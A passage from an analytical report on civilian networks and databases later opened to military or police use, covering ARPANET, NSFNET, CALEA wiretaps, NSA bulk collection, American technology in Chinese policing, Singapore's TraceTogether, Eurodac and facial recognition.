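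A major war can invalidate such a figure within months. Ukrainian forces downed 24,000 copter drones in August 2026, about 16 times the minimum total for all the attacks on Haugstvedt's list. An annual hazard calculated from the quiet years would not have predicted this.

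## Networks whose permitted uses were widened by operators and governments

The operator of a shared network keeps control of it for as long as it runs, whereas a drone maker loses most of its control over a drone once it is sold. The operator can admit new users or permit new kinds of traffic without replacing any equipment, and a government that regulates the operator can do the same by statute or order. Such a decision can affect every user on the same day. It usually leaves a dated text that anyone can compare with the original rule, unless the government keeps the new rule secret.

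### ARPANET and MILNET

The internet has partly military origins. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for the internet's best-known ancestor, the ARPANET, which linked three universities and the Stanford Research Institute in 1969. The network split data into packets and could route them around failed machines.

According to DARPA (2025), the Defense Department became interested in using computers for command and control around 1972, when the agency gave the ARPANET its first major demonstration. In 1975 the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the armed forces' communications, took over running the network. By 1977 the ARPANET had expanded across military bases, government laboratories and universities, according to DARPA's timeline.

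In the spring of 1983 the Defense Department began to separate the ARPANET's military and research users. *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23* (Heiden, 1983) announced a new network for operational military computers, called MILNET, effective 4 April. It would remain fully integrated with the ARPANET until the operators could split the two. The split was meant to protect the military computers better and to return the ARPANET to "its original purpose as a small experimental research network".

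The operators planned to divide the network at first through settings alone. The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983) told users that from 4 October the existing packet switches would sort all connected computers into separate communities. Computers in different communities could reach each other only through gateways called mail bridges, which would pass email freely but allow file transfer and remote login only between approved pairs of machines. Separate wiring was due in early 1984, but that depended on telephone companies, which in some cases took over a year to deliver a circuit.

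A military agency paid for the ARPANET, so its use by the armed forces is not a case of a civilian technology turned military. Its purpose did change, however, from experiment to daily operations. The operator later reversed that change, which was easier because the military users got their own network.

### NSFNET's acceptable use policy

In 1986, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds American research, opened a backbone called NSFNET to link universities with its supercomputers. Regional networks connected the campuses, and the backbone carried traffic between regions free of charge if it met NSF's acceptable use policy, which was meant to limit the network to stated purposes.

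NSF rewrote the backbone's permitted purpose several times. The 1988 draft policy required use to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities", according to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a discussion among people who study or helped build the early internet. The interim version, NSF (1990), referred to research and education in and among academic institutions. A new version, which Partan (1992) circulated in February 1992, covered "open research and education". That June, NSF (1992) also admitted companies' research arms when they took part in open scholarly work, and declared use for other purposes unacceptable. Companies could announce new products for research or teaching over the backbone, but they could not advertise.

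NSF could not judge compliance from the traffic, because routers forward packets by address, and an address doesn't show whether a physicist's email is about an experiment or about selling a car. Staff therefore questioned applicants before connecting them. Before the 1991 changes, they asked plainly commercial applicants whether their use would directly support research, as one participant recalled in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. The regional networks put acceptable-use terms into their customer agreements, while NSF kept the authority to interpret its policy, according to BTW Media's *The acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule*.

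Some services were hard to classify. MCI Mail, a commercial email service, got permission to exchange messages with the research networks and began doing so in 1989. There was also a dispute over Dialog, which sold database searches. A chemist who searches a paid database is doing research, but the search also earns the company a fee.

Businesses that did not qualify to use the backbone used other networks. From about 1990, PSINet and UUNET sold connections over their own lines, and in 1991 they helped found the Commercial Internet Exchange, where members exchanged traffic with no restrictions on its purpose. The same year ANS, the nonprofit that by then operated the NSFNET backbone, set up a subsidiary to sell business connections over the same network, so research and business traffic could share a line under different terms.

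Sources disagree about when NSFNET opened to commerce. Press (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, noticed that NSF's website gives March 1991, although the policy of June 1992 still restricts commercial use. NSF had probably accepted commercial traffic on the shared lines while keeping its own subsidised service for research, which may explain the discrepancy. Enforcement may also have been weak. Grudin (2015), in the same discussion, recalled visiting a leading networking institute in 1993, remarking that commercial traffic seemed to have begun, and being told that enforcement was lax.

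In October 1992 Congress gave NSF explicit authority to support networks that carried traffic besides research and education. NSF shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995, and its users moved to commercial providers that did not restrict traffic by purpose. NSF's rule limiting what the backbone could be used for had lasted about seven years from its first draft. The rule probably encouraged companies to build their own networks, which then made it irrelevant.

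NSFNET drifted towards commercial use, but it was not turned to military or police use. A count of civilian systems that were should therefore record it as unchanged over the roughly nine years it operated before closing.

### Wiretaps: from telephone switches to broadband

American police had tapped telephones for most of the twentieth century. By the early 1990s, digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones were making this harder, because investigators could no longer count on finding a suspect's calls on one pair of wires. The FBI asked Congress for help, and in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The Act gave police no new authority to wiretap, but it required telephone carriers to design their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police who have a court order or other lawful authority.

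Congress excluded "information services", which included email and online services. But it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, treat a service as a carrier if the service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service and doing so was in the public interest.

In March 2004 the Justice Department and its agencies asked the FCC to extend CALEA to the internet. In August 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband companies with their own lines and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. CALEA excludes information services, and the FCC had already classified cable broadband as one under general telecommunications law. The FCC reasoned that CALEA's exclusion was narrower, so the same connection could be an information service under one statute and count as a carrier's service under the other. Universities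 and technology companies sued. A federal appeals court upheld the order in June 2006 by two votes to one; the dissenting judge argued that Congress had plainly left broadband out. Providers had to comply by 14 May 2007.

Police were monitoring the internet before this order. In late 1995 federal investigators used what the Justice Department called the first court-ordered wiretap on a computer network to trace an intruder who was using Harvard's system. By 2000 the FBI was installing its own monitoring software, Carnivore, at commercial internet providers.

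The security case for CALEA is that a court order to tap a suspect is of little use if the network can't be tapped, and that suspects could avoid surveillance by switching from telephone lines to internet calls. American judges authorise a few thousand criminal wiretaps a year, so the power affects a small part of the population. Without built-in access, police might also turn to cruder methods that capture more people's traffic.

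Critics answer that an intruder who takes over the controls of an interception function can use it as police do. In 2004 and 2005 unknown attackers used functions built into the switches of Vodafone Greece to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American agencies disclosed that hackers linked to China's government had broken into several US carriers and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. Any estimate of the benefits of police access has to include the cost of securing it, but these cases don't establish that police should have no access. Smaller providers and universities also objected to paying for equipment they might never be asked to use.

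### The bulk collection disclosed in 2013

In bulk collection, an agency takes everyone's records and then looks for targets, whereas a wiretap order names the target first. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service. The order required the telephone company Verizon to hand over daily records of its customers' calls, with the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations.

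Telephone companies made call records to route calls and send bills. The NSA began collecting these records in bulk in October 2001, first on the president's authority and from May 2006 under orders from a secret surveillance court. The court relied on a law that let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and accepted that the whole collection was relevant because analysts might need to search any part of it. The government widened the use of the records without installing new switches or issuing a public rule.

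Snowden's documents also described programmes that obtained messages from internet companies and copied traffic from backbone cables with carriers' help. A 2008 law required the targets to be foreigners outside the United States, but the NSA also collected messages that Americans exchanged with them.

Officials defended the bulk collection of phone records as a way to find a terrorist's contacts quickly. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not identify any threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Six months later the board found the programme aimed at foreigners' messages valuable. The evidence was therefore much better for collection that began with a target. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

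### Dates and lags for the networks

| Network or service | First use | Wider use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | Military-funded research, 1969 | Expansion across military bases by 1977 | Up to 8 years; separation began in 1983 |
| NSFNET | Academic research, 1986 | Commercial email in 1989; business traffic on the same lines in 1991 | 3 to 5 years, towards commerce |
| Commercial internet access in the US | Paid access, about 1990 | FBI monitoring by 2000; built-in interception required from 2007 | Up to 10 years for monitoring, about 17 for the requirement |
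| Internet telephony | Vonage, an early mass-market service, 2002 | Covered by the 2005 order; compliance due in 2007 | 3 years to the order, 5 to compliance |
| Telephone call records | Routing and billing, long before 2001 | Bulk collection by the NSA from October 2001 | No useful starting date |

Measured by the date of the rule, the change for internet access appears to have taken about seven years longer than it did in practice. Secrecy can also delay the evidence for years. USA Today reported the NSA's collection of call records in May 2006, more than four years after it began, and the public first saw a court order in 2013. A researcher who surveyed American telephone networks in 2005 could have wrongly recorded them as free of bulk surveillance.

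### Network equipment in Chinese policing

Companies that build networks can also supply the police directly. Kang (2025) found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system over the previous 25 years. The Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, published on 9 September, used tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, confidential government documents, thousands of procurement records and interviews with more than 100 people.

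The Golden Shield, a programme to digitise China's police, was the centre of the system. The government began planning it soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. According to Kang, IBM worked on its second phase in 2009 with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor. Huadi's blueprint described databases that would track hundreds of thousands of people online. The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* also lists mapping software from IBM, Oracle and Esri for a police system that detects when blacklisted people leave a province or village.

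Banks and hospitals also need many of these products, such as servers, databases and hard drives, so a company that sells them to anyone is making a dual-use sale when the police buy them. But several companies advertised directly to the police. In 2022 Seagate promoted hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that would help police control "key persons", the official term for people on a watchlist. Other firms promoted face-matching systems. Such marketing makes it hard to argue that police later diverted a neutral product.

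IBM's i2 software was made for police and intelligence analysts, so Chinese police used it for its original purpose, but IBM lost control of it. IBM licensed a Shanghai firm, Landasoft, to sell i2 in China, and leaked emails indicate that Landasoft copied it for a product of its own. That product powered the platform police used to assess much of the population of Xinjiang, a region in China's far west. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were then detained. IBM said it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and had no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's public security bureau. It also said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, but that could not undo the copying.

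IBM called any dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had no knowledge that anyone was abusing the older systems. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it knowingly sold technology to the military or police for the Golden Shield updates. Amazon's cloud division said Landasoft had briefly used very limited services, and not for the software used in the Xinjiang crackdown. IBM, Dell, Cisco, Intel and others said they followed export rules. Xinjiang's government said it used surveillance to fight terrorism and crime and did not target any ethnic group.

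The companies' claims about export law may be correct even if AP's account of the sales is accurate. Sanctions experts told AP that the American ban on police equipment, adopted after Tiananmen, did not account for newer technologies or general-use products. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, notes AP's finding that Republican and Democratic administrations had encouraged the trade.

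AP looked for American products inside Chinese police systems, so its findings can't show what share of American technology sales to China ended up there. In a count of civilian technologies later turned to police use, most of the documented sales would be classed as either dual-use or police sales from the start. They are better evidence that a supplier's general description of its product reveals little about the buyers it is courting.

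### The lawsuit against Cisco

Cisco makes routers and other network equipment, and courts have considered its part in the Golden Shield for longer than any other company's. In 2011 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives in California, alleging that the company had helped design the system to identify Falun Gong members online and that police used the results to detain and torture them. The plaintiffs also cited marketing in which Cisco promised to support the campaign against the movement. Documents leaked in 2008 show that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity. Cisco disputes the allegations, and told AP that the case could expose American companies to suits "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services".

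The case against Cisco has never reached trial, so no court has decided whether the company only sold standard dual-use routers and the police chose how to use them, or whether its engineers tailored the system to find Falun Gong members. If they did tailor it, coercion was the approved purpose from the first contract.

A district court dismissed the suit in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived most of it in 2023. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, as the Trump administration had urged, Newsday reported. The order granting review, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), left out one of the company's three questions: whether a supplier can be liable if it knows about abuses but does not intend to assist them. For companies that sell general-purpose technology, that question may matter most.

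The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that such suits interfere with foreign policy and that creating them is Congress's job. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover those who aid and abet torture. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling closed the courts to nearly every future victim who sues under the 1789 law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the ruling ended any effective examination of Cisco's conduct under federal law.

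The case continues on narrower grounds. The plaintiffs also sued under state law for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and they now argue that the 1789 statute still lets a federal court hear those claims. Cisco replies that they raised the argument too late and that the Constitution does not allow it. Both sides filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit on 2 September 2026, according to *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*, whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. If Cisco wins, the plaintiffs would have to take those claims to state court, at least fifteen years after they sued.

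## Databases opened to the police: contact tracing and asylum fingerprints

A database of named people is easier to repurpose for policing than a communications network. American police needed new equipment to tap broadband lines, and regulators spent years deciding who had to install it. The records of a health ministry or an asylum office already link names to contacts, places or fingerprints, so investigators need only permission to read them.

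Many countries have a general law that lets police order anyone to hand over information relevant to a crime. Such a law also covers any database that officials create later, unless the legislature exempts that database. Police may therefore have access from the first day, even while ministers promise that they won't. Singapore's police used such a power to request data from the contact-tracing app TraceTogether.

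If the law that created a database bars the police from using it, legislators have to amend that law to give them access, which is slower and happens in public. The European Union did so for Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints.

### TraceTogether from launch to deletion

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged short-range Bluetooth signals, and each kept an encrypted log of the phones it had been near. If a user caught COVID-19, the health ministry could ask for the log and warn the people in it. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Launch Of New App For Contact Tracing* (2020), users consented to the use of their phone number and data for contact tracing, the approved purpose, and the authorities knew nothing of a log until its owner sent it.

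Mothership (2021) reported that someone stabbed a jogger to death in the northeast of the city on 10 May and that police charged a 20-year-old man a week later. Police asked for TraceTogether data but learned nothing useful because the suspect didn't have the app.

On 4 and 5 June two ministers told Parliament that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. One of them was Vivian Balakrishnan, who ran Smart Nation, the government's digital programme. According to a timeline in Mothership (2021), the error came out in late October, when a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure the Criminal Procedure Code didn't apply, even in a murder case. His staff checked and told him it did apply, and the police had already requested data once. Ministers then discussed whether to exempt TraceTogether from the Code.

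The public learned of this on 4 January 2021, when Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, told Parliament on behalf of the home affairs ministry that police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, for criminal investigations. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." He meant section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police order a person to produce data. He explained that to get TraceTogether data, police would demand the phone or the token, a small device that did the same job.

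The government then put a bill through Parliament in one sitting at the start of February. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), public bodies could use the data only for contact tracing, except that police could use it to investigate and prosecute seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. These limits overrode every other law. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, or both. The same rules covered SafeEntry, the national system for checking in to buildings.

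The police never used the exception. Home affairs minister Shanmugam (2022) confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that the 2020 request was still the only one. By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted the tracing data, except data connected with the murder. The police will keep the murder data indefinitely because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence many years later, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

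TraceTogether belongs in a count of repurposed systems because the February law made police access a standing rule. One fruitless request would not normally count as lasting use on its own. The case should carry the label for changes made openly by a legislature.

The government gave the month of the murder but not the date of the police request, so the exact lag between launch and request is unknown. Police can't have asked before 10 May, seven weeks after the launch, and they had asked by late October, when Balakrishnan's staff told him. The lag was therefore between seven weeks and about seven months. Measuring to the date of the law instead would give ten and a half months.

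### The argument over police access

The government argued that tracing data deserved no more protection than other private records. Balakrishnan pointed out that police can already demand phone and bank records under the same power, and said they should be able to obtain any class of data when lives are at stake. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, gave the example of a terrorist attack, after which police might use contact records to find the attackers' associates before they struck again. He also promised that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve each request, and that the police would log who read the data.

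Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, replied as leader of the opposition that police already had cameras, seized phones, witnesses and forensic evidence. He thought tracing data would add little, while a loss of trust could weaken the pandemic response. His colleague Lim asked why nobody in government had corrected the ministers' assurances for so many months. Their Workers' Party still voted for the bill because it left the police with less power than section 20 had given them.

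Siew (2021) reported in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* that the Progress Singapore Party opposed the bill, while a member of the governing party asked whether it could also cover crimes against children and vulnerable people.

Singh was probably right about the value to the police, who made one request in almost four years and got nothing useful from it. The damage to trust is harder to judge. Fortune (2021) reported that public support fell after the disclosure, yet the share of residents with the app or token rose from 78% in early January to more than 80% by 1 February. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* puts the share at about 90% that September. But the government had made wide take-up a condition for easing restrictions and linked the app to SafeEntry, so people had reasons to sign up whether or not they trusted it. Singh asked how many users turned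 Bluetooth off after entering a building, which would have been a better test of trust.

Parliament could have exempted the data completely, as Australia did. In May 2020 Australian legislators made it a crime to use data from the national app, COVIDSafe, for almost anything except contact tracing. Asked about that model, Tan said that every country was different and that Singapore's approach had kept Singapore safe.

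### Pandemic apps as a group

TraceTogether is a famous case, but we can't tell from it alone how often police used pandemic apps. However, researchers also compiled lists of these apps without regard to whether police later used them.

MIT Technology Review kept a list of contact-tracing apps. In *Improvement of Contact Tracing with Citizen's Distributed Risk Maps*, Rebollo, Benito and colleagues (2021) found 49 apps on it at the end of February 2021 and added Spain's, for a total of 50. Roughly 80% had rules that limited the use of data to public health. In *Digital exposure notification tools*, Nebeker, Kareem and colleagues (2023) searched more widely and found 224 COVID-19 apps in 127 countries in mid-2021. Of these, 128 warned users that they had been near an infected person. Many were regional, including 27 in American states, so the list of 50 is a better base for counting national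 apps.

The broadest search for misuse came from the Associated Press. In 2022, after more than a year of interviews and document research, Burke, Federman and colleagues, in *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, described cases on several continents. Together with TraceTogether and the German app Luca, the cases that involved app data are these:

| System | Police or intelligence use | Place in a count of national apps |
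|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | One police request in 2020; access for serious offences by law from 2021 | Included |
| Health codes, China | Red codes stopped people on their way to a protest in 2022 | Included if a movement pass counts as a tracing app |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Intelligence agencies collected data "incidentally", as their inspector-general reported in November 2020 | Included only if collection without use counts |
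| Check-in app, Western Australia | Police obtained the records of 2,439 people who attended a race | Excluded: a state's check-in system |
| Luca, Germany | Police in Mainz obtained the records of 21 restaurant guests in 2021 | Excluded: a private check-in system |

The Chinese case is the most serious. Residents of most cities needed a green code on their phones to travel, and a red one meant quarantine. In June 2022, customers of a bank that had frozen their deposits set out for Zhengzhou to protest. One man had tested negative, but his code turned red when he scanned it at the station, and police took him to a basement with three others who had come to protest. A government inquiry later found that 1,317 people, many of whom had planned to protest, had received red codes.

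In Australia the inspector-general found no evidence that the intelligence agencies had decrypted, accessed or used the COVIDSafe data, so there is no lasting use to count. That leaves one or two of the 50 apps (2% to 4%), or 6% if COVIDSafe is counted. These are minimums, partly because English-language reporters will have missed cases elsewhere. Most of the apps also ran for only two or three years, so police had little time to take an interest in the data.

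Police seem to have been more interested in check-in records than in Bluetooth logs. Check-in systems recorded names, phone numbers and arrival times at a known place, which help detectives find witnesses, while a Bluetooth log shows only that two phones were close together. Western Australia's police used check-in records after someone shot dead a biker gang leader at the race, although the state's premier had promised that only contact tracers would see them. Police solved the murder by other means. Police in Queensland and Victoria also sought check-in data, and legislators in both states then tightened the rules. There is no comparable list of check-in systems, so we can't calculate a rate from these cases.

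A count by country gives a higher figure. For its *COVID-19 Data Explorer* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute looked for evidence of repurposing in 34 countries, chosen for regional balance. The sample includes Australia, China, Germany and Singapore, so at least four of the 34 countries (12%) had a case if any pandemic app counts, including check-in systems and COVIDSafe.

### Whether on-phone storage kept police out

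Developers disagreed early in the pandemic about how much information a government's server should hold. In a centralised app, the server issues the temporary codes that phones exchange, and it can match each code to a registered user. When an infected person uploads a log, officials can see whom that person met.

In a decentralised app, each phone generates random codes. An infected user uploads only the codes their own phone sent out. Every other phone downloads this list and checks locally whether it has received any of the codes. The server has no record of who met whom, so police have no list of contacts to ask for. Of the 128 apps in Nebeker and colleagues' search, 75 used a shared interface that Google and Apple built for such apps.

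Both centralised and decentralised apps can store data on the phone, so the phrase "on-phone storage" does not distinguish them. TraceTogether kept its logs on the phone until the user sent them, but it was centralised because the government could turn the codes back into phone numbers. Researchers disagree about which apps count as centralised. Rebollo and colleagues class Australia's COVIDSafe as centralised, while Woodhams's *COVID-19 Digital Rights Tracker* lists it as decentralised and TraceTogether as centralised, even though COVIDSafe was built on TraceTogether's design.

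Of the 50 apps, about 30 were decentralised and 20 centralised. If COVIDSafe and the Chinese health codes both count as centralised, all three possible cases fall in the centralised group:

- centralised apps: 3 of 20, or 15%
- decentralised apps: 0 of 30

The gap is suggestive, but it rests on only three cases. If police interest were unrelated to design, all three would still fall among the 20 centralised apps about 6% of the time. Counting only Singapore and Australia raises that to 16%. Finding no cases among the other 30 apps is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%.

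The larger search, by Nebeker and colleagues, gives a similar result. It recorded 33 apps that collected data centrally and 93 that kept data on the phone. If the same three cases are all among the 33, that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. However, the researchers couldn't classify the other 98 apps, and dozens of the on-phone apps shared Google and Apple's software, so the 93 can't be treated as separate tests.

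Governments chose the app designs, and one that wants more control over its residents may both prefer a central server and give its police wider powers. The counts alone therefore can't show how much the design itself affected police access. The technical argument is better evidence that decentralised apps were safer, since nobody can order a health ministry to produce a contact list it doesn't have.

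Encryption on a central server gives weaker protection, as the German app Luca showed. Restaurants and bars used it in place of paper guest lists. It stored check-ins centrally, but its operator could not read them, and a guest list could be decrypted only if both the venue and the local health office cooperated. After a man's fatal fall outside a Mainz restaurant in November 2021, police asked the health office for the guest list. The encryption worked as designed, but the office treated the death as if it were an infection and the restaurant agreed to release its data, so police were able to contact 21 possible witnesses. German law allowed the use of such data only for contact tracing, and prosecutors later accepted that they had lacked a legal basis.

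### Pandemic surveillance that didn't use app data

Burke and colleagues also describe surveillance that had nothing to do with the apps, and including it would inflate the count. In May 2021 the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, sent threatening text messages to people it had located near clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds received them, including some who only worked nearby. The agency had used the same phone-tracking technology against militants before the government turned it to contact tracing in 2020, so the system was coercive before it was used for public health. Alongside this mass phone tracking, Israel's health ministry had a separate decentralised app, Hamagen, which compared location histories on the user's own phone.

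In Hyderabad, India, police used tablets that could check faces against a database of criminals to photograph people who weren't wearing masks. Here too the police ran the system from the start. A social activist sued to find out why they had photographed him and to limit the use of face recognition. The police denied scanning his picture.

### Eurodac's twelve years

Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, began operating on 15 January 2003. Under the EU's Dublin rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the state through which the person entered. To find out which, officials compare the applicant's fingerprints with those that other states have sent to the central database. The regulation that created Eurodac in December 2000 allowed officials to process the central data only for this purpose.

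Police access took several attempts:

- In December 2008 the European Commission proposed a revision of the rules, without police access.
- In September 2009 it added police access. The plan lapsed that December, when the Lisbon Treaty changed how the EU makes law on policing.
- In October 2010 the Commission left police access out, hoping for a quicker agreement.
- In May 2012 it put police access back.
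- In June 2013 the European Parliament and the member states adopted the new regulation, and police could search from 20 July 2015.

Police therefore gained access to Eurodac twelve and a half years after it began operating. The purpose set in its founding law lasted longer than the ministers' promises in Singapore, probably because two EU institutions had to agree to change it. But the 2000 regulation also let each country store the fingerprints it had taken in a national database under its own law. Some police forces could have accessed asylum seekers' fingerprints that way, so the figure of twelve and a half years applies only to the central system.

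Supporters of police access argued that a crime-scene print with no match in a police database might match an asylum file in another country, which investigators would otherwise have to find by asking each state in turn. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission had not shown that access was needed. Critics also saw unequal treatment, since a search of Eurodac can identify only the foreigners in it, who had no real choice about giving their fingerprints. The 2013 regulation met some of these concerns. Police could search only in a specific case of terrorism or serious crime, after checking national fingerprint databases and those of other member states, and a separate authority had to verify each request.

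The EU has since widened the database again. The full title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) now covers identifying people staying illegally and requests from police and Europol, the EU's police agency, as well as asylum. *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026), from Poland's Personal Data Protection Office, reports that the regulation has applied since 12 June 2026. Officials now also record face images and register children from the age of six, down from 14 under the earlier rules. In certain cases, they may note that a person is a security risk. Each country must arrange a yearly independent inspection of police access, including a sample of the requests.

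Only 11 of the 27 EU member states had declared themselves fully ready eleven days before the Eurodac rollout, according to Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*. Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints in the statistics for 2025, 6.8 million of them from applications for protection. The great majority of the people police can search for are therefore in the database because they asked for asylum.

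### The EU's other border databases

Eurodac is one of five large EU databases for borders and migration.

| Database | Main contents | Start of operation | Police access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System | Alerts on wanted and missing people, stolen goods and entry bans | 1995 | From the start |
| Eurodac | Fingerprints of asylum seekers and irregular migrants | 2003 | Gained in July 2015 |
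| Visa Information System | Visa applications, with fingerprints and photographs | October 2011 | Foreseen in the 2008 law; began in September 2013 |
| Entry/Exit System | Border crossings by short-stay visitors from outside the EU | October 2025 | In the founding law |
| ETIAS | Travel permits for visitors who need no visa | Planned for late 2026 | In the founding law |

Of the five databases, only Eurodac gained police access through a later change of purpose. Police searches of the visa database were part of the original plan. Legislators provided for them in 2008, before the system held any records, although police did not begin searching it until almost two years after it opened.

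The share of one in five is a poor measure of how far police access has spread, because since 2008 the EU has written police searches into the founding law of each new border database, leaving no later change to count. If newer databases have a lower rate of repurposing than Eurodac, this may be the reason. Legislation from 2019 also provides for a shared store of identity data from Eurodac and the visa, entry and travel-permit systems. Police may use this store to identify a person where national law allows it.

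## Facial recognition: research, identity photos and police searches

Face recognition can start from photographs that already exist, whereas officials had to take asylum seekers' fingerprints before anyone could search the prints. Most adults have given a photograph to a licensing office or posted one online. An agency can make an archive of these photographs searchable without contacting the people in them, who may never learn that the archive's use has changed.

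### From a photograph to a match

Face recognition software first finds the face in an image and corrects for its size and angle. It then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. Apple's photo software uses 128 numbers per face, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists, so the software compares the lists and gives each pair a similarity score.

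A phone that unlocks by face compares the face with one stored template and accepts it if the similarity score passes a threshold. In a police search, the software compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, with every template in a database. It returns either the faces that pass the threshold or a ranked list of a fixed length. *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that the FBI's national system returns between two and 50 candidates, as the user chooses, even if none is a close match.

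The size of the database matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. That error rate would hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but a search of five million licence photos would turn up about five wrong people on average. A stricter threshold for matches would remove some of them but would also miss more of the people the police are looking for.

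Facial recognition software can compute templates from old photographs, so nobody has to sit for a new one. The FBI had kept mugshots in a digital database since 1999, but users could search them only by name or FBI number. In December 2011 it began a pilot that let police in a few states search by face. About 70% of the 30 million photos in the new system were mugshots from the old one. The mugshots were police records from the start, so this isn't a case of civilian data being turned to police use, but the same method works on any archive of faces.

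### Military and intelligence funding came first

Intelligence and military agencies funded early work on face recognition, and civilian uses such as photo tagging and phone unlocking came later. In the mid-1960s the mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe and two colleagues in California built one of the first systems with money from an intelligence agency they did not name. A person marked the eyes, nose and mouth on each photograph by hand, and a computer compared the distances between them. In 1993 the US Defense Department started a programme called FERET, which paid for research and collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people so that developers could test their software on the same faces.

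Facial recognition software is dual-use, and its purpose does not change when British police use it in parked vans to compare passers-by with a watchlist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) includes this system among the six it compares across countries. The purpose of the photographs does change in many cases, because people often gave them for a civilian reason.

### Surveillance words in patents

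Face recognition is part of computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of computer vision research contributes to surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

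Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were cited in any patent, 50% were cited in at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents therefore grew from about 330 to about 1,840, while the number cited only in other patents grew from about 330 to about 490.

These figures depend on how the researchers defined a surveillance patent. They first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and listed words that pointed to data about people. They then checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, such as "store", which usually meant computer storage. A program searched the patents for the remaining 57 words and phrases, and any patent containing at least one counted as a surveillance patent. The list includes "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "purchase"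 and "pedestrian", so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count.

A paper also counts if even one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. If 30% of patents contained a listed word by chance, a paper with one citing patent would have a 30% chance of counting, and a paper with five would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5). Some of the rise could therefore have occurred because more patents cited each paper, or because patents grew longer and named more possible uses.

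Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering data that someone can connect to other people. Their close reading supports the result under that definition, since 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in the sample involved extracting data about humans. This is good evidence that the field is largely about observing people, but much weaker evidence about police or military use, because the definition also covers shopping recommendations.

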